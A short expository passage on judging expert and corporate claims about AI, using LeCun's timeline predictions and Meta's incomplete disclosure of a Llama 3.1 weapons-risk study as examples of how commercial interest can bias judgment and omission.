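When LeCun said that human-level AI was years away, he gave reasons that anyone could examine, but he also asked people to trust his judgment of how hard the remaining problems were. His employer's commercial interest is a reason to discount that judgment somewhat, because it may have biased him. His record of predictions is a stronger reason, because it shows how often he was wrong.

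Commercial interest can also affect which facts a company discloses. Its report can be accurate and still omit a result that would worry readers. If Meta had published the missing figures from its weapons study of Llama 3.1, outsiders could have checked the conclusion without having to decide how much to trust Meta.
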